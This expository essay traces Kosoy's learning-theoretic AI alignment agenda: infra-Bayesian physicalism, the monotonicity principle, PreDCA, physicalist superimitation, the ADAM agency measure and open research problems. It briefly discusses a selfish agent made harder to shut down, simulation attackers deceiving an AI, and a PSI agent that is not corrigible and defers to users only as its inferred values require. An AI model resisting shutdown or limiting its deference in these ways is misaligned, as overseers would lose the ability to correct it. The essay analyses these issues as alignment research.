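The agent has a reason to run the happy program but no reason to avoid running the suffering one, so it would run the suffering program for any benefit, however small.

In general, if the bridge transform allows a triple (y, α, x), it also allows every triple (y, α′, x) in which α′ is a smaller set that still contains y. A smaller set means that more computations are running. The agent's decisions therefore depend only on

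L_max(y, α) = max { L(y, α′) : α′ ⊆ α and y in α′ }

When more computations run, α shrinks and the maximum covers fewer sets, so L_max either falls or stays the same. This is the *monotonicity principle*. When a reader asked for a version without symbols, Kosoy answered, "Roughly speaking, the more computations the universe runs, the better."

She illustrated it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience as worst and having both, in separate copies, as best. Even if its designer wants it to dislike green rooms, the agent can't prefer a universe with only the red experience to one with both.

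The principle also implies that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome and that creating another, disconnected world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, and Kosoy and Appel note that this would make such an agent harder to shut down. Most people can imagine lives or worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle seems to exclude human values.

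### Can one live with it?

Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, starting with the one they found most plausible. Perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists, in which case the theory of human values needs an extra component. Perhaps the formalism is wrong. Perhaps people who prefer death to a terrible life are expressing uncertainty about what follows death, since nobody can have learned from experience that nothing does. Or perhaps we should accept the principle.

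Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI which learned its user's values and forced them to fit the principle might do little harm. If its only options were the destruction of everything and a future worse than that, it would choose wrongly, but something must already have gone terribly wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no incentive to. I find this unconvincing as a safety argument because it relies on guessing which situations a powerful AI will face. Kosoy and Appel warned that they could easily have overlooked ways for it to fail.

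In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, David Matolcsi objects to the whole approach. He argues that an agent would agree to create a person and torture him for a hundred years if a child got an ice cream in return. He also rejects the defence, which he attributes to Kosoy, that an AI would create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness.

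Matolcsi argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism. He mainly assumes that torturing many identical copies of a person is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it acts as if countless copies of the victim were already suffering there. If badness grew with the square root of the number of copies and there were already a million, one more would add only 0.0005 times as much badness as the first. The agent doesn't assume that there are hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good news.

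Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows any computation to be running somewhere. IBP allows this because a more detailed description of the world may reveal small features that depend on further computations, and the mathematics is well-behaved if moving to such a description only narrows the agent's uncertainty. She conjectured that this property matters for learning but did not know whether it was necessary. Her reply limits Matolcsi's claim, since an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can restrict which computations are running. But it does not rebut the claim for the 2021 version of IBP, whose bridge transform imposes no such restriction.

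About a year after publishing IBP, Kosoy still considered the monotonicity principle the strongest objection to it. She thought every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

### Removing the principle

Kosoy later proposed a solution in a short post, and Ogren wrote it up with proofs in April 2025. The solution replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which counts a program as running only if the hypothesis contains a reason it must run.

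The conservative transform keeps only the contributions in Br(Θ) in which α is as large as possible, so that as few programs as possible are running. It then adds whatever follows from changing outputs in the ways α permits, and makes the set convex and closed. In universe 2, where the lamp is always on, this leaves only α = {0, 1}, so the program doesn't run there, though it still runs in universe 1. If nothing in the hypothesis requires the suffering program to run elsewhere, the loss from leaving it off is now 0 instead of 10, so the agent leaves it off.

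Ogren adds that such an agent would avoid "mindcrime", the harm of simulating a suffering person in too much detail, even inside its own mind. It could estimate how someone would react without running the full computation. He notes that avoiding mindcrime too strictly might prevent the agent from learning, so a designer may have to let it run any computation on one trusted computer.

A drawback of the new, conservative transform is that learning more can add possibilities, which never happens under the original. Ogren gives an example with two possible outputs, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing concludes that the program doesn't run. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program does run, which it had ruled out.

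Kosoy and Appel considered a similar workaround in 2021, keeping only the contributions with the largest α, and expected this loss to interfere with learning. Nobody has shown whether it does, because IBP still has no definition of regret under which an agent can learn, and no regret bounds. Ogren calls this the biggest gap in the theory. Kosoy thinks part of the monotonicity principle will remain in any such results, since an agent can learn that a program is running somewhere but can never be confident that it isn't running anywhere.

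### Quantum mechanics

Gergely Szűcs applied IBP to a real physical theory in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Kosoy posed the question that started the project and contributed several of the main ideas. Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics but not on what it implies about reality, such as whether every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe or only one result occurs. Szűcs outlines a "computationalist interpretation", with examples and theorems about what an agent should believe and value in a quantum world. IBP treats the question of what exists as a question about which computations a quantum universe runs. In the toy examples, these computations may be just the agent's own responses to different inputs.

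Szűcs described the underlying framework as "still somewhat tentative". A commenter on the post asked whether someone could give an infra-Bayesian version of any mathematically precise interpretation. If so, this one's fit with the framework is little evidence that it is correct. A reply to another question attributed the translation between physical theories to computationalism, and said infra-Bayesianism is needed mainly because an agent must be uncertain about its own program's outputs. Ogren recommends the work to readers who want to see IBP applied. Kosoy notes in a short post that the conservative bridge transform still offers a way to translate physical theories such as quantum mechanics into IBP.

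## From precursor detection to physicalist superimitation, 2022–2023

Infra-Bayesian physicalism gave Kosoy a mathematical way to ask which programs the universe runs and which of them are agents. In 2022 she used it to build an alignment proposal, *PreDCA* (precursor detection, classification and assistance), which she sketched in a short post and a talk. An AI following PreDCA looks for its makers in its own model of the world, infers their values from how they behaved before it existed, and acts on those values rather than on a reward signal. Martín Soto summarized and criticized the proposal as part of an application to a training programme for alignment researchers.

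### PreDCA

An agent is a precursor under a given hypothesis if it could have followed a policy that would have kept the AI's source code from running. The engineer who switched on the AI is a precursor. Soto also counts a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago.

For each hypothesis, the AI would:

1. Find all its precursors.
2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Such a precursor is probably an attacker like Mu, who simulates the AI's surroundings to deceive it.
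3. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. Infer their utility functions and combine them into one for the AI to pursue.

This removes two familiar ways for an AI to cheat. The AI has no reward channel to tamper with, and it gains nothing by changing people's values, because only the values they had before it existed count.

Kosoy pointed out a flaw in the definition of a precursor. If a hypothesis specifies that someone builds the AI, supposing otherwise contradicts it, and the mathematics gives no usable answer. She suggested testing looser versions of the hypothesis that leave the person's choice open. Classification was a bigger problem. It might require a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for a good enough classifier. Soto doubted that such a model would help much, because some possible attackers would be very similar to humans.

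Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the classifier was necessary. She now suspected that a physicalist AI and its user would converge on the same beliefs, so an attacker couldn't fool one without fooling the other.

### Imitating someone, only better

By the time she wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy had renamed the proposal *physicalist superimitation* (PSI), and she later renamed it computational superimitation. In superimitation, one agent receives another's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better, whereas the aim in inverse reinforcement learning is usually only to do as well as the person being learned from.

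The imitator needs an advantage over the original agent. The original's utility function can presumably be inferred exactly from its behaviour only if it pursues that function perfectly, and then the imitator has nothing to improve. If the original is imperfect, errors in the inferred utility function may cancel out whatever the imitator gains by optimizing better. Kosoy considered giving the imitator extra sensors and actions, but she wanted it to think better as well. She therefore prefers to make it a metacognitive agent, which can run programs of its choice and learn from their outputs, and to give it a faster computer than the original has.

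The imitator also needs the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, which nobody can learn by watching them. It is also unclear where a person's inputs and outputs are. They could be at the retina and the muscles, or at the surface of the brain. PSI treats the person as a program that the universe runs. Since a program determines a response to every possible input, an AI that found the right program would have the whole policy. Kosoy doesn't know how this would work out for an actual human.

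Soto questioned whether IBP would find the right programs. Suppose one program looks for a proof that some axioms are consistent. Another simulates a person who gets an electric shock if the axioms are contradictory, and outputs whether the person screams. Each output determines the other, so a universe that contains information about the first also contains information about the second. Kosoy answered that simulating a person involves many computations besides the scream, including everything else the person does. If the universe runs only the first program, these other computations don't count as running under the bridge transform.

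### The specification

Kosoy specifies PSI for a single user, and leaves the extension to groups open. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI should:

1. Identify all the agents.
2. Pick out the user.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

It should then choose the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(h) · E(U_h | h, π)

where the sum covers the remaining hypotheses, P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, and U_h is the utility function of the user in h. (This is the ordinary Bayesian version of the formula.)

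To pick out the user, the AI looks at how agents affect one another. For example, if it starts up in a room with one person, who can read everything it prints on a terminal while it watches them through a camera, no other agent in its early history has such a short and tight causal loop with it. In 2022, Kosoy had suggested measuring this by calculating how much information about the AI's actions would reach each agent's observations, and how soon, if the AI acted at random. If it printed ten random digits, the person at the terminal would see all ten at once, while someone in another city would see none.

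The designers would have to make sure that nothing else in the room counts as an agent. Kosoy compares the danger to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist tests a teleporter on himself and merges with an insect. As in PreDCA, the AI infers values only from the user's past before the AI began to influence the user.

Soto asked whether an attacker running a simulation could give itself a tighter loop with the AI than the human has. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to reproduce what the AI would see in reality, or the AI will refute it. The simulation therefore has to compute how the user and the AI respond to each other, so the attacker can't loosen their loop. At best the attacker becomes a second user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that has two users.

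Two optional steps change how the AI combines hypotheses. The AI infers each possible user's prior as well as their utility function, and then simulates Nash bargaining among these users, with the policy it has already chosen as the fallback if they fail to agree. They may all gain from bargaining, because each judges a policy by their own beliefs instead of the AI's. Suppose that, compared with the fallback, one policy would give the first of two possible users 3 more points and the second 1 more, while another would give each of them 2 more. Nash bargaining selects the second policy because it maximizes the product of the gains, which is 4 instead of 3. Kosoy added these steps because the simpler version doesn't allow for acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about one another.

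All of this is informal. The specification describes what the AI should maximize, and Kosoy hopes that some practical algorithm can approximate it, but nobody knows what that algorithm would be.

### A measure of agency

PSI needs a way to tell an agent from a rock. Kosoy's candidate is the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure* (ADAM). It considers every goal a policy might be pursuing, and compares how hard it is to do as well at that goal with how complicated the goal is:

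g(π) = max over U, M of [ min { K(π′) : E_M(U | π′) ≥ E_M(U | π) } − K(U, M) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the policy to be scored, and U is a utility function it might be pursuing.
- M is a universal programming language, which determines a simplicity prior like AIXI's.
- E_M(U | π) is the expected utility of π under that prior.
- K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something.

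The minimum is therefore the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π.

Suppose a chess program is a million bits long and can't be compressed. The shortest program that wins as often is 500,000 bits long, and describing the goal of winning at chess together with a suitable prior takes 10,000 bits. The chess program then scores at least 490,000.

Any behaviour can also be explained by a contrived utility function that rewards doing exactly what the agent does. For the chess program, only programs that make the same moves score as well under this function, so the first term rises to a million bits. But the function must specify those moves, which also takes about a million bits, so the difference is roughly zero. ADAM takes the maximum over all goals, so it selects winning at chess as the explanation.

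Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values, even to an observer who prefers simple explanations. The same moves can fit opposite goals, as with the father who loses at chess. Kosoy disagrees with their conclusion. ADAM always treats behaviour as a competent attempt to maximize something, which rules out the explanation that a player who wins was trying to lose. Competence is a reasonable assumption about agents, but it comes from the definition and not from the behaviour.

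The 2022 version of the measure was based on how rarely a random policy would do as well, which depends on how random policies are drawn. Suppose a 100-bit program makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices. If random policies choose by coin toss, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches all its choices, so a utility function contrived to reward exactly those choices scores about 1,000 − 100 = 900 bits. One reader worried that PreDCA would therefore identify a person's goal as acting exactly like a copy of their own brain. The problem disappears if shorter programs are more likely to be drawn, since the chance of drawing this policy is then about one in 2¹⁰⁰ and the score is about zero.

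Kosoy lists a few properties of ADAM that are easy to prove. AIXI has an infinite score, because no program does as well. A computable policy can't score much more than the length of its own program, because that program does equally well. Changing the language used to measure K changes the score by at most a constant. She also conjectures that random policies almost always score low, although they take many bits to describe.

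A reader found a more serious problem. A program can approximate AIXI by following a short general recipe with a limit on computing time, and even an enormous limit can be written in a few bits. Such a program would be a powerful optimizer, yet its score might be little more than the length of the recipe. Kosoy agreed and said this was why she considered ADAM in its current form only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computing time as well as length.

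### The uniqueness conjecture

PSI also requires that an agent's behaviour determine its utility function reasonably well. Kosoy doesn't expect this for a rock, but she does for a highly agentic policy, and she stated a conjecture about the extreme case. If the same policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, then the two should be "locally equivalent". This means that around any complete history x there is a neighbourhood of similar histories y in which

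U₁(y) = a·U₂(y) + b, with a > 0

The constants a and b may vary from one neighbourhood to another. Rescaling a utility function in this way doesn't change which gambles an agent prefers, so if the conjecture is true, behaviour determines the agent's preferences among sufficiently similar histories.

Readers refuted the conjecture in the comments. One asked whether a Go program would play any differently if some strange position it never reaches were worth −1.01 instead of −1, and Kosoy then saw that the conjecture was false as stated. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the utility of everything after an action the policy never chooses is set to 0. The policy is still optimal, because the change only makes the avoided action less attractive. But if the original utility function varied after that action, no rescaling with a > 0 can make it constant there.

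A second counterexample doesn't depend on actions the agent avoids. Let k be the number of consecutive 1s the agent observes from the start. Under a suitable prior, always taking the action most likely to produce a 1 is optimal for both 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. Each extra 1 adds half as much as the one before under the first function and a third as much under the second, so they aren't locally equivalent near an endless run of 1s. The policy in this example is very simple, though, so its ADAM score is finite. The reader suspected that the conjecture would still fail if the score had to be infinite, but had no counterexample.

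Kosoy notes that other versions might still be true. The first counterexample is more worrying for PSI. An AI that knows more than its user may have good reasons to do things that the user would never do, and the user's behaviour may be weak evidence of how they would value the results. Even a true version of the conjecture would cover only perfect agents whose prior is known.

### The alignment criterion

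Kosoy considers an AI aligned if it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. A rational user choosing which AI to run would pick one that meets this criterion, because they can judge the options only by their own values and beliefs.

Under the criterion, the AI shares the user's beliefs, including any mistaken ones, only as a starting point. If a doctor and a patient start with the same beliefs and only the doctor has seen the test results, the patient should expect the doctor to choose a better treatment than the patient would.

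The criterion requires the AI to have the right values, roughly what other researchers call outer alignment, and to start from beliefs the user would endorse. Kosoy argues that the second requirement implies inner alignment, the absence of daemons. In learning theory, a daemon has to enter through a hypothesis, and an AI with the user's beliefs wouldn't come to believe a hypothesis that the user would reject.

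Soto objected that a daemon might instead arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses, especially if the AI relies on complicated shortcuts. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis. This answers the objection only if someone finds such an algorithm for hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world.

The criterion doesn't require corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Once a PSI agent was confident that it had identified its user, it would defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function required. Kosoy considered this a weakness of PreDCA, though she doubts that corrigibility is a natural enough concept to formalize.

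### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

The argument that PSI would start from acceptable beliefs depends on the *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*. Under this conjecture, two IBP agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Cartesian agents can disagree even if they run the same code, because each treats its own observations as special. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Simulators then have more reason to deceive Alice, so she will give the hypothesis that she is in a simulation more credence than Bob does. If both are physicalists and Alice watches Bob closely, anyone who simulates her experiences must also simulate Bob. Bob knows this and counts the simulated Bob as himself, so he gives that hypothesis about as much credence as Alice does. If the AI is Alice and the user is Bob, the AI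 would accept an attacker's hypothesis only if the user would too.

An attacker might try to use a simulation of the user so crude that the user wouldn't recognize it as themself. Kosoy doubts this would work, because the simulation must be good enough that the AI can't tell it from reality. If necessary, she would have the AI count crude simulations as agents too.

The conjecture is informal. IBP doesn't really have an update rule, so the beliefs an agent converges to are not well defined in general. In 2022 Kosoy was also unsure whether the two agents would need similar utility functions. If they did, the argument might be circular, since the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user it identifies. The 2023 statement omits this condition, but nobody has proved that the conjecture holds without it.

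Another gap is that the AI's prior must be similar to the user's. Kosoy expects them to differ about as much as two versions of Solomonoff's prior based on different programming languages. Both agents could overcome this difference by learning if the world had no traps, but in a world with traps, the AI might do something irreversible that the user would have avoided based on their own prior. Kosoy thinks the difference may not be critical, and that if it is, the AI could make more use of the prior it infers for the user.

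### Do people have utility functions?

A common objection to PSI is that humans are too irrational or inconsistent to have a utility function. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is "good" or "safe" already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it has no exact position, since nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. She adds that people often change their behaviour once they learn it is irrational, which suggests that the irrationality comes from limited information, limited computing power or noise, and not from what they value.

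Some critics think a person is several agents with different goals, or has goals that change over time. Kosoy replies that the theory may need to be extended, or that these agents may cooperate so well that they behave like one. She would start with the simplest model and complicate it only once it is well understood and clearly inadequate.

This is a good defence of the assumption that people have values, but PSI needs more than that. A powerful optimizer might exploit a small error in a utility function, even though an astronomer can tolerate a small error in the sun's centre of mass. In 2022 Kosoy suspected that an imperfect agent's utility function would be somewhat ambiguous, and that the AI could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious, but neither claim has been proved.

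### Is the user a physicalist?

A utility function inferred from a person also depends on what kind of agent the AI takes them to be. In 2023 Kosoy saw three possibilities:

- The user is a physicalist, and so is the AI. The agreement conjecture could then apply to both, but somebody would have to explain how human values fit the monotonicity principle, or remove it from IBP.
- The user is a Cartesian agent, and the AI is a new kind of agent that gives the user's viewpoint a privileged place instead of its own. Kosoy had only an early sketch of how to formalize this.
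- The user is Cartesian, but the AI is a physicalist that translates the user's values into its own terms. The monotonicity principle would distort those values, though Kosoy still thought this might do little harm.

The later fix for monotonicity, which Kosoy calls seemingly satisfactory, makes the first and third options more attractive, but it doesn't settle which kind of agent a person is. If people are Cartesian, the agreement conjecture doesn't apply to them, and PSI would need another argument that the user would accept the AI's beliefs.

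## The 2023 restatement of the agenda

By 2023 most of what Kosoy and Appel had published was mathematics, and Kosoy kept having to explain its purpose in private conversations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* was her attempt to put that explanation in writing. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a sympathetic outsider's summary, had already reported trouble following her point of view, which it attributed partly to how the ideas were explained. People also confused the agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which is one part of it and has no obvious bearing on alignment without the rest.

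Kosoy also wanted to recruit researchers. Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme barely speeds it up. Kosoy thought they would stack in LTA, because it had many problems that people could work on in parallel. An organization called ALTER had just announced a prize for such work, and entrants needed a guide to the problems. Kosoy also wanted to explain PSI properly, which was hard to do without its context.

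Readers often asked Kosoy how a particular subproblem, such as nonrealizability, was relevant to alignment. Her article gives a general answer that applies to any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands. An AI that lacks that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If an AI has it, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make the designers miss it. The strength of this argument depends on how small the target is, which was much of what Kosoy and Shah had disagreed about.

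### The five problems

Kosoy describes each problem as a gap in what theorists know about AIXI or a defect in AIXI itself.

**Computational limits.** No computer can run AIXI. Limiting the running time of the programs in its prior makes the agent computable but usually still far too slow. Theorists know some priors that let an agent approach the best average performance in polynomial time, such as priors over MDPs with few states. But these priors exclude traps, usually have no preference for simple hypotheses, and can't describe anything as complicated as the real world.

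A frequentist guarantee, such as a regret bound, holds for each possible environment separately rather than on average over a prior. Kosoy wants one because an agent that does well on average over many imaginary universes may do badly in the one we live in. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets, which she sees as a hint that such guarantees exist. Traps, nonrealizability and password guessing make these guarantees hard to obtain.

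**Value ontology.** AIXI's utility depends on what it observes, but people care about things they never see. Suppose an AI should minimize the number of people with malaria, x, and all it observes is a health ministry's report, d. The obvious workaround is to replace the utility function U(x) with its expected value given the report:

U′(d) = E[U(x) | d]

Suppose the report lists 1,000 cases, and the AI thinks it equally likely that the report is complete or that it covers only a tenth of cases. The AI values the report at −5,500, the average of −1,000 and −10,000. Kosoy finds three faults with this. First, the average mixes two possible worlds, but a frequentist guarantee has to hold in the real one. Second, an assumption that makes learning feasible may be natural for U, which here depends only on the number of cases, but not for U′, which also depends on everything the AI believes about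 ministries. Third, two agents with different observations have no common domain on which to compare their values.

**Cartesian privilege.** This is the problem that led to infra-Bayesian physicalism.

**A descriptive theory of agents.** AIXI describes what an ideal agent would do with a given goal, but not how to tell which systems in the world are agents or what they want. Knowing this matters both for learning human values and for noticing when training has accidentally produced an agent. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward under a universal prior. Kosoy objects that the score depends heavily on the programming language used to define the prior, and that the reward is built in from the start. She intended ADAM, her measure of agency, to avoid both problems.

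She also lists a "nonproblem", AIXI's reliance on expected utility. She thinks a useful objection has to offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve, whereas critics usually attack one of its axioms. Infra-Bayesianism, quantilization and Nash bargaining all depart from expected utility in some way, but each came out of work on a particular problem and can still be rewritten as expected utility in a game against Murphy.

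### The password example

Password guessing shows that regret bounds can fail badly even in a world without traps. One might hope for a bound of the form

Regret ≤ C · Kᵃ · τᵇ · Tᵈ, with d < 1

K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, which measures how much there is to learn. τ is the diameter, the average time the fastest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. C is a constant. The hope was reasonable because Russo and Van Roy had proved a similar result for bandits, which are problems with only one state. In bandits, regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which also measures how much there is to learn.

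Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal where the agent enters a password of n binary digits, one at a time. After the last digit, a wrong password sends the agent back to the beginning, and the right one takes it to a state where it gets 1 point per step for as long as it stays. The agent can always start again, so there is no trap.

Suppose the password has 40 digits. Describing the environment takes about 40 bits plus a constant for the rules of the terminal, and someone who knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 80 steps. With a = b = 1, d = 1/2 and C = 1, the bound for a trillion steps would be

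40 × 80 × √10¹² = 3.2 billion

In a trillion steps the agent can try 25 billion passwords out of about 1.1 trillion, so its chance of finding the right one is roughly 2%. The best policy earns almost a trillion points. The agent's regret, averaged over all passwords, is therefore at least 97% of a trillion, about 300 times the supposed bound. With larger exponents on K and τ, the bound still fails, but at larger n, because the agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ tries, which eventually exceeds any power of n.

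Two earlier essays in the agenda sought bounds that depend on something finer than the number of hypotheses or states. *Entropic Regret I* derives one for deterministic environments without traps, using the entropy of the prior and a learning-theoretic dimension. *Dimensional regret without resets* extends the approach to environments that involve chance. The password example shows why entropy can't be enough by itself, since 40 random binary digits have only 40 bits of entropy.

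Kosoy proposes to fix this by changing the benchmark for regret. An agent can find a random password only by trying every possibility, so she would treat the password like the result of a coin toss rather than a fact the agent failed to learn. The agent would then be compared with one that knows how the terminal works but not the password. This changes the regret without changing the best policy. Even an ideal agent has enormous regret if each password is a separate hypothesis, but it has none if "a terminal with a random password" is a single hypothesis.

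Kosoy suggests using *sophistication*, a concept from algorithmic statistics, to decide which information is random. A description is split into a program and an input whose combined length is almost as short as possible. The shortest program that allows this contains the structure, and the input is noise. In the terminal example, the program contains the rules and the input is the password. Kosoy hopes for a bound with separate terms for structure and noise, but offers no theorem. The split also depends on how far the combined length may exceed the minimum.

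### Eighteen research directions

Most of the article is a list of 18 research directions. Kosoy groups them roughly by problem but notes that many are relevant to several problems.

| Problem | Directions |
|---|---|
| Computational limits | 1. Frugal compositional languages; 2. Deep learning theory |
| Nonrealizability | 3. Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning; 4. Guarantees from simplicity priors; 5. Agnostic reinforcement learning |
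| Traps | 6. Metacognitive agents; 7. Approximation algorithms for Bayesian planning; 8. Expanding the safety envelope |
| Better regret bounds for simple environments | 9. Unifilar MDPs; 10. Foreground MDPs; 11. A standard "dimension" for reinforcement learning; 12. Epistemic regret bounds |
| Several agents | 13. Population games; 14. Logit equilibria; 15. The infra-Bayesian veil of ignorance |
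| Value ontology | 16. Hidden rewards |
| Descriptive theory of agents | 17. ADAM |
| Cartesian privilege | 18. Infra-Bayesian physicalism |

One competitor to infra-Bayesianism is agnostic reinforcement learning, which allows the agent's regret to grow in proportion to the number of steps T, at a rate limited by how far the nearest hypothesis is from the truth. If that rate is 0.01 points per step, the guarantee allows a regret of 10,000 points over a million steps, plus a sublinear term. Kosoy prefers infra-Bayesianism partly because she can rewrite agnostic guarantees as infra-Bayesian ones.

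The directions on simple environments are close to mainstream theory. A unifilar MDP is an environment whose state is determined by the agent's history, but the agent isn't told which features of that history matter. Kosoy later learned that the idea already existed as the "regular decision process". Ronca and De Giacomo had proved results about learning such processes by assuming that an agent acting at random has a good chance of reaching every state. That assumption excludes environments where the agent must enter a long password, since random typing gets a password of 40 binary digits right about once in a trillion attempts. In a foreground MDP, part of the world, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. The agent can't get trapped by something it doesn't affect, so a regret bound should depend only on the diameter of the rest of the world.

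### Cooperation from learning

An infra-Bayesian agent plans as if against an opponent, called Murphy, so it can easily handle two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player treats the other as Murphy. If both can randomize and their hypotheses include the game, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Other games are harder, because learning theory should explain when agents cooperate. One direction starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each strategy can consist only of an opening move and a fixed response to each of the other player's possible last moves. Over 1,000 rounds, it is then a Nash equilibrium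 for both players to always defect. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both to play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

In a *logit equilibrium*, players choose better strategies more often but don't always choose the best one. Against someone who always defects, tit for tat earns 999 points and constant defection earns 1,000, so players who are nearly indifferent to a single point will use both. If 1% of opponents play tit for tat and the rest always defect, constant defection earns 1,000.04 on average and tit for tat earns about 1,019, so more players switch to it and its advantage grows. Kosoy conjectured that in any repeated game between strategies with finite memory, every logit equilibrium approaches an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else, if players respond to large payoff differences but not to tiny ones.

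Another direction uses copies of a single agent. Each copy runs the same code but may have a different role, and Murphy has to predict what the agent would do in every role before the agent learns its own. The best policy maximizes the sum of the roles' payoffs, weighted by the agent's prior probability for each role. Suppose plan X gives role 1 four points and role 2 one point, while plan Y gives each of them two. If the roles are equally likely, X is worth 2.5 and Y 2. If role 1 has a probability of 20%, X is worth 1.6 and the agent chooses Y. Kosoy notes that the prior works as a notion of fairness. Real agents are rarely exact copies, and she had only early ideas about agents that are similar but not identical.

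### Hidden rewards

Kosoy had been working on value ontology since 2019. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a regret bound for agents that never perceive their reward but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may involve some loss. The approach lacked a simple way to write down the reward.

In the hidden-rewards direction, the designer specifies an ontology, which consists of a set of hidden states, constraints on how they change, and the observation each state produces. The reward depends on the hidden state. A hypothesis about the world fills in the details that the ontology leaves open. Ruling out traps is no longer enough to make learning possible, because two hypotheses may predict the same observations but different rewards. The theory of partial monitoring classifies when learning is possible in the simpler case of environments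 without states, and Kosoy proposed extending it.

An ontology may also rule out observations the agent could make. If every hidden state produces an image of paperclips or of an empty shelf, the agent has no way to interpret an image of a cat. Kosoy considers this undesirable because an ontology is part of the agent's values, and the world need not conform to it. She called an ontology "undogmatic" if it is compatible with any observations. In 2023 she didn't know whether a finite undogmatic ontology could support a reward that is both learnable and truly hidden, but she later added a way to construct many examples.

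### Frugal compositional languages

A learner that stores an MDP as a table needs time and data in proportion to the number of states. If the world has 20 objects and each can be in 10 states, the table has 10²⁰ rows. A realistic agent therefore has to describe the world by its parts and how they fit together. AIXI uses programs, which can describe anything, but some run for a very long time or forever. Cutting them off at a fixed limit works badly, perhaps because the limit is unrelated to how the programs are built from parts.

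Kosoy wants a "frugal" language, one in which every short description is also cheap to plan with. The language would give her a prior that:

- assigns more probability to simpler hypotheses;
- is rich enough for sophisticated models of the real world;
- contains only hypotheses whose best policy the agent can find in polynomial time;
- allows efficient learning with a good regret bound, if there are no traps.

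The most developed candidate in 2023 was *compositional polytope-MDPs*, a language with two operations. One combines parts that don't affect each other. If the 20 objects are independent, 20 tables of 10 rows replace the table with 10²⁰ rows. The other operation stacks processes that run on different time scales. A delivery driver steers from second to second and chooses the next town from hour to hour. The hourly plan depends on the steering only through where the van ends up, so the driver can plan on each scale almost separately. Reaching a certain junction has value in the faster process only because of what it makes possible in the slower one, and Kosoy sees this as a natural way to define instrumental value.

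The best policy for any description in this language can be computed in time polynomial in the description's length, which meets the third requirement. The language falls well short of the second requirement, since most things in the real world do affect one another. Kosoy lists remaining work that includes adding operations, deciding how states appear to the agent as observations, and proving regret bounds. Her other starting points were infra-Bayesian logic and string machines (a way of building automata from diagrams), and she thought the right answer might combine several starting points.

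### Metacognitive agents

A metacognitive agent has two interfaces. It uses the external interface to act on the world and observe it, like any agent in reinforcement learning. It can use the internal interface to run any program and see the output. It therefore learns about mathematics the same way it learns about the world, by trying things, and its beliefs about the two can depend on each other.

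Kosoy was mainly motivated by the problem of traps, which make even approximately optimal planning NP-hard. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a bridge will bear its weight. It can't learn this by trial and error, because the first mistake is fatal, but it can simulate the bridge as often as it likes, since running a program rarely does irreversible harm. The internal interface is thus almost free of traps, and an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to plan in the dangerous outside world.

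Kosoy suggests putting all the agent's beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The agent starts from a single simple statement, that some specified program generated the world at random, and is uncertain about what that program outputs. The statement can be exactly true of any computable world, even one too complicated for the agent to simulate. Nonrealizability remains, because no agent can have a complete and correct model of what all programs do, but it now concerns computations, which the agent can experiment on safely. Some of these computations are relevant to how the agent itself should learn, so it could arguably use them to improve its own learning algorithm. This is Kosoy's new approach to the self-improvement problem of 2018.

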